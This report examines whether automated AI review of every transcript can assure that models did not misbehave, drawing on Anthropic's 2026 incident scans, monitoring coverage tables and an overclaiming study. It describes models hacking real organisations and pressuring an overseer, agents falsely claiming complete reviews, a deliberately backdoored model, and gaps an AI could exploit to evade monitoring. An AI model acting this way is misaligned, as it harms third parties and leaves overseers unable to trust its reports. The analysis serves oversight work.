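# What exhaustive automated review of AI transcripts can and cannot assure

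## What is automated review of every transcript, and what does assurance mean?

Automated transcript review is the use of AI models to read the stored records of what other AI models said and did, and to look for misbehaviour. It mainly covers AI agents, which work through a task in a loop. An agent chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Agents now do a great deal of work that no person watches. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to a company figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026).

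Every AI session leaves a transcript, and transcripts accumulate faster than people can read them. A company can have people carefully read a random sample, or it can use AI models to read every transcript in a stated collection, which is called exhaustive review. Unlike a sample, exhaustive review seems to let the company say what the collection does not contain as well as what it does.

### What a transcript contains

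A transcript is the stored record of one AI session. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and it normally produces one transcript. Such records can hold the instructions and messages given to the model, the text and commands it produced, the tools' responses, and details such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*).

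In an invented example, a travel company runs an agent that books flights. The transcript opens with the company's instructions, which include a rule to charge only the card the customer has chosen. A customer asks for a seat to Lisbon on Friday and picks the card ending in 4410. The agent calls the payment tool, which returns a "card declined" error. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, the agent writes that there is a second card on file and that using it will get the booking through. It calls the payment tool again with the second card and gets a confirmation number. Its closing message gives the customer the number and wishes them a good trip, but doesn't mention the card.

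Real agents have done much the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) collected 21,730 runs on nine sets of test tasks and used AI models to help read the logs from four of the sets. It found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and others that looked up a test's answers online instead of working them out. The logs from all the runs came to 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 115,000 per run.

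In the Lisbon transcript, the misconduct takes up one line in the middle. A reviewer who skipped to the end would see that the request was fulfilled. Without the chain of thought, a reviewer would see that the wrong card was charged but would have to guess why. Whether the chain of thought is available depends on the model and the setup.

### How a monitor works

A monitor is an automated reviewer, usually an AI model with written instructions, that reads transcripts and marks suspicious ones. Much depends on those instructions. A monitor told to look for "harmful actions" might miss the Lisbon booking, while one told to look for "any payment with a card the customer did not choose" would have something definite to check. Dubois and colleagues advise defining every category, giving examples of what does and does not count, and supplying context that the transcript lacks. In their own worked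 example, the reviewing model sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and they had to rewrite the prompt.

The monitor then reads the transcript, either all at once or in pieces, which helps because models tend to lose track of material in the middle of long texts. It returns a verdict (yes or no), a category, or a score, say from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. Many designers also ask for an explanation and the relevant lines, because monitors sometimes report content that is not there. If the monitor returns a score, someone has to set the threshold at which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent transcripts.

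A large company still gets far more flags than people can read, so a second stage filters them. Anthropic described its system in an April 2026 risk report. One monitor read what the model wrote, including its chain of thought, and another also read the prompts. Second-stage filters removed common kinds of false alarm and discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read prompts. A summarising tool then picked out the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

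Pistillo and colleagues compare that last figure with a later one from the same company, roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. The two numbers come from different publications, so the ratio is approximate, but it suggests that a person reads about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Even a filter that removed 95% of 100,000 flags would leave 5,000. The software that summarises and ranks must therefore do most of the remaining selection of what a person sees.

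A case can drop out at any of these stages. Claude Mythos Preview, the model assessed in Anthropic's April report, twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The rate at which a company's monitor raises flags therefore doesn't show how often anyone sees the flagged cases.

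### Three times at which a monitor can read

A retrospective review examines stored transcripts, usually because something has raised a question. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. The set of transcripts in such a review is no longer growing, so the reviewer can count them and reread them with better instructions.

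Continuous monitoring after the fact, which engineers call offline or asynchronous monitoring, reviews new transcripts as work continues. It happens too late to prevent an action, but it may be early enough to reverse the consequences or keep the action from being repeated. The April pipeline used this kind of monitoring.

Live blocking checks an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, built that summer, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does more harm here than in offline review, because it interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic does not run its customer-facing cyber classifiers during cybersecurity tests, since they would flag too much of the work the tests require.

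None of these forms of automated review has to cover every transcript. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated review on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the travel company has 1,000 transcripts and a monitor that looks for payments with the wrong card. Suppose also that someone knows exactly which transcripts contain such a payment, although in practice no one ever does.

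| | Wrong card used | No wrong card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of transcripts that contain the misbehaviour, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many AI papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the chance that the monitor flags a transcript that contains the misbehaviour, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the chance that it flags a transcript that does not, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the misbehaviour, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. People often confuse precision with sensitivity, which divides the same 80 transcripts by the 100 that contain the misbehaviour instead of the 125 that were flagged.

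At first the company sees only the right-hand column, which shows 125 flagged transcripts and 875 unflagged ones. If people read the 125, they can sort them into 80 and 45 and calculate the precision. They still cannot calculate the sensitivity or the prevalence, because the 20 missed cases are among the 875 transcripts that nobody has read. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell researchers to read some of the unflagged transcripts too.

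### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Auditors distinguish two kinds of risk when they review large collections of records. The first, sampling risk, is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because the reviewer examined only part of the collection. If three transcripts out of 1,000 contain a wrong-card payment and a reviewer picks 100 at random, there is about a 73% chance that the sample contains none of the three. The reviewer could read all 100 correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the full set.

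Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for a reason other than having examined only a sample, such as misreading an item. Exhaustive review removes sampling risk for the collection it covers but does not change non-sampling risk.

An automated review can cover every transcript and still miss relevant cases. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often models had refused to attempt cybersecurity exercises, and began with a simple search for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry". Such a search can run over every transcript in a database, which avoids sampling error, but it found a few refusals and missed others that the models had worded differently.

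Monitors built on AI models interpret transcripts better, and their mistakes are subtler. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which an agent reports success although the state of the system shows that the agent failed. AI judges given the record of the run often accepted the report, and the paper attributes this error to their reliance on confident closing messages. The cheerful last line of the Lisbon transcript could mislead them in the same way.

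Anthropic published a more serious example in September 2026. During a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had connected to the real internet, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Throughout its chain of thought, the model described the setting as a simulation. When Anthropic later ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%, although both versions of the transcript contained the relevant evidence.

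Another non-sampling risk is that the collection may be incomplete before review begins. Coverage is the share of what the models did that is recorded and reaches the monitor. It can be poor even when the monitor reviews every transcript in the collection.

### What assurance means

The term "assurance" comes from auditing, where it means a conclusion about a subject, measured against stated criteria and based on evidence that others can rely on. In a financial audit, the subject is a company's accounts, the criteria are the accounting rules, and the result is used by investors and lenders who will never see the invoices. In a review of transcripts, the subject might be everything a company's agents did in a quarter. The criteria would be a written definition of misbehaviour, and the evidence would have to include some test of the monitor as well as its output. Without criteria, a statement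 that nothing serious happened depends on what the reviewer considered serious.

Auditors also say how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, supported by enough suitable evidence. Limited assurance means less confidence, and the reviewer usually reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem.

### Four claims a review might support

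The weakest claim a company can make after a review is "we found these cases". To support it, people have to confirm that the flagged transcripts contain the misbehaviour. Missed cases do not make the claim false, so the travel company can truthfully report 80 wrong-card payments even if the review missed another 20.

"The rate is below this figure" is a claim about the whole collection, including the transcripts that weren't flagged. If the travel company concluded from its 80 confirmed cases that the rate was no higher than 8%, it would be wrong, since the true rate is 10%. It could correct the figure if it knew the monitor's sensitivity, because 80 cases divided by 0.8 gives 100. So the company can make this claim even if the monitor misses some cases, as long as it has a sound estimate of how many. If the claim is about everything the agents did, the company also needs to know the coverage.

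The claim "there were no others" is false if the review missed even one case, so any estimate of missed cases above zero contradicts it. Readers may also mistake a company's weaker statement for this claim. After scanning about 481 million transcripts in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "found no other cases of similar or worse severity". Taken literally, that sentence describes what the search found, which makes it close to "we found these cases", but readers could easily remember it as saying that no other cases existed.

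"There will be none" is a claim about the future, so even a perfect reading of past transcripts could not establish it. To test its own methods, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect the model, although its monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Anthropic's staff were not then using its models in any way that would have triggered the behaviour. If such a model had been in ordinary use, a flawless review of every internal transcript could have correctly found no cases, and a new tool could have triggered the first one the following week.

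## What did Anthropic's scans of 141,006 and 481 million transcripts find and miss?

Anthropic ran two large searches of its own transcripts in the summer of 2026. The first covered 141,006 runs and missed a serious incident. The second covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else the company considered as serious. In the same weeks, Anthropic reinterpreted some of the transcripts it had already found.

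### The July scan

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. To find out whether its own models had done anything similar, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day, staff found some transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

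Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In such exercises, a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

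Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target. When the model could not complete the exercise, it found the company online and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package described in the previous section. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

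These runs each involved at least ten hours of active work, and the earliest known at the time dated from April. Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quoted the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

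### Why the scan missed a fourth incident

In August, Anthropic's staff began assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to review the incidents. They came across a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the July scan had missed. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident happened in January 2026, about three months before the earliest case Anthropic had known of, and went unnoticed for about seven months.

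An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on another of Irregular's exercises when it accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It then looked for another way to finish, reached the internet and got into a machine that belonged to an outside organisation. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

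Anthropic attributes the omission to the method it used in July. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on what it calls an agentic search. The company does not describe the search further, but the term usually means that an AI agent decides which queries to run and which files to open. An agent can find relevant material quickly, but it may not apply the same test to every file, and it can be hard to tell afterwards what it covered.

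The figure of 141,006 therefore meant less than it seemed to in July. In September, Anthropic described the 141,006 as transcripts in which it had "believed" Claude could have obtained internet access. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether the missing set was outside the 141,006 or among them but unsearched. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* treats it as a separate batch, which seems the more natural reading. If that is right, the error was probably in choosing which transcripts to include, and a monitor could have read all 141,006 without a mistake and still missed the January incident.

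The gap surfaced because an outside evaluator needed the files, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that a check within the July scan would have exposed it. The January run left its test environment by the same route as the internal research model's run, which the July scan did find. Searching all stored runs the same way for traffic along that route might have caught both, but Anthropic has not said whether it tried this at the time.

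### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to a collection about 3,400 times as large. Anthropic says the collection included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It also included reinforcement learning environments, where models train by trial and reward, and logs from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work.

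The search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Anthropic does not say what software it used for this, but an ordinary text search can find addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first had flagged, about 1.9% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

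Every transcript went through the first stage of the scan, but Claude reviewed fewer than two in every hundred. The scan went no further with transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, whatever else they contained. This was sensible for Anthropic's purpose, which was to find models that had got onto the internet and harmed outsiders, because such a run would normally leave addresses in the transcript. But it was a poor way to find misbehaviour in general, since an agent can falsify a test result or plant a bug in internal code without going online. When Claude Mythos Preview deleted jobs on a computing cluster by mistake, the transcript need not have contained a public address.

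Even for internet incidents, the result depends on how severity was judged. The phrase "similar or worse" does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic did not say how many it found or what criteria Claude used to rank them. A reviewer looking for break-ins, for instance, might rate a false statement on a public web form as minor even if the agency that received it considered it serious.

The scan found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic designed the search after studying those incidents, and all four came from exercises built by the same partner. Finding them shows that the search could detect cases of that kind, and is much weaker evidence that it would detect an incident that looked different.

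A comparable case was already public when Anthropic reported this result. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had described its cybersecurity testing of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In the worst case, the model reportedly tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Anthropic excluded this incident from its September assessment and dealt with it separately in October. Its statement about "no other cases" therefore applied only to the company's own collection of transcripts, not to everything Claude had done.

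### How Anthropic's interpretation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a test). According to the prompts, there was no internet access, and in its chain of thought Claude often called what it encountered a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed this, "arguably reasonably", and had simply carried out the exercise.

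By September, Anthropic instead thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also described the models as reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. The simulation story had misled one of Anthropic's monitors and had also shaped the company's first account.

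The researchers went beyond reading the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which had not changed. In one experiment, they showed each tool result from the run, without its surrounding context, to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% in the original run. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so in the middle of the task.

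The researchers also edited the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue from there. When they added signs that the network was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it carried on with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief that the network was not real had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more. Belief did matter when the evidence was explicit. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it.

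Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this made almost no difference to how often it acted against the target. But a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted lowered that rate from about 69% to 23%. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

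The experiments also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Even a perfect reading of the transcript would not have revealed this, because a single run gives little idea of how often a model would do the same thing.

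The September interpretation has its own uncertainties. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states, gave only weak hints that it doubted its own story. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders whose output staff could not check in full, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. In its revised account, the configuration error remains the immediate cause, and the models' conduct is a second failure that the error exposed.

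### Questions from Congress

Before Anthropic published its second assessment, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and 21 colleagues in Congress had raised both the possibility of undiscovered incidents and the reliance on Claude's stated reasoning. In a letter to the company dated 10 August (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026), they asked whether Anthropic believed it had identified every unauthorised action by the models involved, and on what basis it could assure them "that no comparable incident remains undiscovered". They also pointed to Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what is driving its behaviour. They asked why the transcripts, if the company had no other evidence, were strong enough to support its description of the incidents as operational failures.

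Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed questions the company had not fully answered. Two were directly about the scan. Casar asked which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked again whether anyone had collected and reviewed network logs from the test environments. Such logs can record traffic leaving a machine even when it doesn't appear in a transcript. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs of the incidents.

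Anthropic defended its July account by saying that it had put speed first. It had published within a week of finding the incidents, said it would update the post if details changed, and withheld most transcripts to protect the organisations affected. On 31 August, it wrote that an in-depth analysis was under way.

Anthropic's assessment of 9 September answered some of Casar's questions. It reported that there had been more than three incidents, and it included the Mythos 5 transcript and results from the kind of follow-up experiments that the first letter had asked about. It said that the missing transcripts were discovered in August, but not when the company learned of the January incident, so it is unclear whether Anthropic already knew about that incident when it replied to Congress on 24 August. According to Casar, that reply still dated the earliest incident to April.

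The scope of the first scan, in July, also remained largely unclear. Anthropic had said that the 141,006 runs came from cybersecurity evaluations, which it began running in February 2025, but not whether the runs went back that far or which models they covered. Without this information, outsiders cannot work out which tests the scan left out or compare its scope with the later scan's.

### Disclosures since September

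More incidents came to light within weeks. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that Anthropic had told the US government about cases it discovered in late September. A model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. A State Department official said that the department had not processed any of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems. White House officials responded that AI companies must report such incidents, but did not make clear what the penalties would be.

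At least the application in May predates the scan of 481 million transcripts, but Curi and colleagues do not report whether the scan included its transcript. If it did not, the scan's coverage was incomplete. If it did, the first stage may not have flagged the transcript, or Claude may have reviewed it and either failed to recognise the problem or judged it less serious than breaking into a company's database. In that last case, Anthropic's September statement would still be literally true.

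An independent account could settle some of this, but METR does not appear to have published its investigation of the four incidents by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, assesses a different document and is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. For now, almost everything known about what went into the two scans and how Claude decided which cases were severe comes from Anthropic.

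## Do the transcripts cover everything the models did?

A review of "every transcript" covers only the transcripts someone chose to include. That person decides which systems to collect from, which dates to cover and which kinds of use to leave out. Outsiders can seldom work out which transcripts were included. When Anthropic described the sources of the 481 million transcripts in its September scan, it mentioned "many non-cyber evaluations" without naming them and ended with "and more". Its July scan had missed an incident because the search left out one set of transcripts.

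A review of "every transcript" can miss misbehaviour in four ways, even if the monitor makes no mistakes about what it reads. At the invented travel company, an employee might start a booking agent from a laptop that saves no transcripts. The company might save the transcripts of its airport kiosks but never send them to the monitor. The monitor might receive the Lisbon transcript but read only the customer's messages. Or the transcript might end with a confirmation number, and the harm, an overdraft fee on the second card, might not appear in a bank's records until a week later.

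Coverage depends on how much the company records and how much of that it sends to the monitor. If the travel company saves transcripts of 95% of its agents' sessions and sends 40% of those to the monitor, its coverage is 38%. A monitor with 80% sensitivity would then flag about 30% of all wrong-card payments. This assumes such payments are equally common in the sessions the monitor doesn't review, which may be far from true.

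### Activity that nobody logged

In its August 2026 Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its own models, Anthropic described an employee whose AI use it was not logging. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran outside monitoring. Anthropic found out about the agents because one of the subagents deleted a large number of jobs.

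Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. If the subagent had copied files instead, there might have been no visible sign of it.

The sessions that lacked logging also lacked permission checks, possibly because an old or improvised set-up can easily miss several controls at once. A company therefore can't assume that its unlogged sessions resemble its logged ones. A low rate of misbehaviour in sessions with working controls is only weak evidence that the rate is also low in sessions without them.

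Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the permission checks. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as acknowledging that its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees, or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's safety policy includes a goal called "eyes on everything", which is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. The company intends to finish this and several other measures by the time its models speed up AI research beyond a set threshold. Thezvi thought it was not close to completing them in August.

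### Logs that the monitor never receives

Most internal use at Anthropic leaves a log, but a monitor may read only a small part of it. The Risk Report gave rates for internal use as of mid-July, which thezvi quotes and rud.is lists in a table. By then, one monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, read only the models' output, and another, Claude Opus 4.8, also read the prompts.

| Type of internal use | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
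|---|---|---|
| Output with a chain of thought, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with a chain of thought and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Steps in the most common coding agents where a tool call might have a significant effect | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
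| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompts and output | All |

Despite the word "all" in the first row, the monitors covered only most internal users, and the row does not count output without a chain of thought. Anthropic also excluded some non-coding use from offline monitoring. It said it logged most of this excluded traffic, which implies some was neither monitored nor logged.

At a rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads one request in 500. If Anthropic samples individual requests, as its wording suggests, the monitor is much more likely to read part of a long session than a short one. The chance is about 2% for a session of ten requests and about 63% for a session of 500. An agent's prompt normally repeats the earlier steps, so one sampled request can show much of what came before it. This probably explains why, according to rud.is, roughly half the tokens from agent software reached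 the prompt-reading monitor at some point, although it sampled only a quarter of the relevant steps. But a request sampled halfway through a session doesn't show what the agent did afterwards.

The rates are higher for steps in which a model uses a tool, presumably because those steps can directly change something. thezvi objects that a model can plan or try to persuade a user without calling a tool, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review. The 0.02% sample of all traffic would provide that chance if Anthropic applied it consistently. Anthropic also acknowledged that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it left the specifics out of the public version.

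In the Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's description, as thezvi quotes it, does not support rud.is's claim that all of these incidents happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. That rate applied to internal traffic, whereas outside organisations had built or run the tests. AISI ran its own test of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the report. A company's list can easily omit sessions whose records another organisation holds.

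On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally relied on sampled reviews afterwards. It did not give the sampling rate.

Anthropic's April risk report had already listed the coverage of internal monitoring as something to improve. By the end of August, the company had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which might prevent a repeat of the deleted jobs. These changes should make the July percentages out of date, but Anthropic did not publish new ones or say which uses the monitoring still did not cover.

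During the same month, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. The company limited this finding to evaluations it ran in its own sandbox software. That excludes tests like those behind the July incidents, which took place in an outside company's environment.

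### Eleven months of contractor conversations

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk with its models and rate the answers. The company's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, left out this category of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later discovered a gap in its safeguards on these platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon blocked none of this traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

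The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording flags or sending them to any reviewer. The number of recorded flags from these platforms would have been zero whether or not anyone had asked for help with a weapon.

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and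 harmful uses.

People therefore read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or about 8%. Sorting the transcripts by origin was reasonable, because a red-teamer's job is to ask alarming questions. But Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have suited their plan. That person's transcripts would have been among the 378. If three of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time.

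The scan read only the human turns, which makes sense when the aim is to find people who want a weapon, but it could also miss a case in which the model gave dangerous details in reply to a harmless-looking question. rud.is describes the material as "retained transcripts", so "every human turn" would not include any conversations Anthropic had deleted.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and it believes meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction. thezvi is less sure, since an attacker stuck at one step might need only one good answer.

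Anthropic concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. It also changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The February report had not included the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so even a perfect review of everything it covered would have missed all of these conversations.

### When the reviewer does not open every file

A transcript can be on the list and still go unread. In a fixed pipeline, an ordinary program passes each transcript on the list to the monitor and logs which ones it delivered. In an agentic search like Anthropic's in July, the agent chooses what to open, and unless people check its actions, their only evidence of what it read is its final report.

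Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are accurate. They gave agents five tasks that involved reviewing a folder of files: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud infrastructure set-up, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except for three tasks that one model refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each task's files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and they asked the agents to report the scope of their reviews.

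The researchers then worked out from the recorded tool calls what each agent had read. They used a lenient standard, counting an agent as having touched a file if even one line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's context. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared this record with the agent's final report.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
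| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left files unread and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the unread files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Even when the agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines in about 18% of runs.

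Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. An agent reported a defect 83% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the agent's context, and less than 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77% of the defects, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

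In a separate experiment with six of the models, splitting the work among subagents generally raised the share of runs that touched every file, but it did not make the reports more likely to disclose incomplete coverage. Of the reviews with subagents that were still incomplete, 83% to 100%, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

The exact percentages do not carry over to transcript review. The researchers tested only five tasks, and they made them demanding because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. A monitor that receives one transcript at a time also cannot skip a file, although it may still overlook parts of a long one. But an agent searching a large archive of transcripts has a similar job to the agents in the study, and probably a more tedious one. All twelve models misled their users in more than half of their incomplete reviews, so an AI reviewer's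 claim to have read everything is poor evidence on its own that it did.

To check what the reviewer read without asking it, a company can compare the list of transcripts with the reviewer's tool calls, as the researchers did, and count lines as well as files. It can then send anything unread back to the reviewer. The comparison would show whether the reviewer had read everything on the list, but not whether the list was complete.

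### Testing the list against other records

To find transcripts missing from the list, a company has to start from another record of what its models did and look for the transcript that matches each entry. Auditors do something similar when they check whether the data a client gave them are complete.

A network log records connections between machines, which can be checked against the transcripts. If a test environment contacted an outside address at 3:10 one morning, there should be a transcript of a run that was active at that time. If there isn't, a transcript may be missing. A connection during a supposedly offline test suggests that the test environment was not fully isolated, even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The contents are often encrypted, so the log may show that a model reached a server without showing what it did there. The log also won't show harm that stays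 inside one machine.

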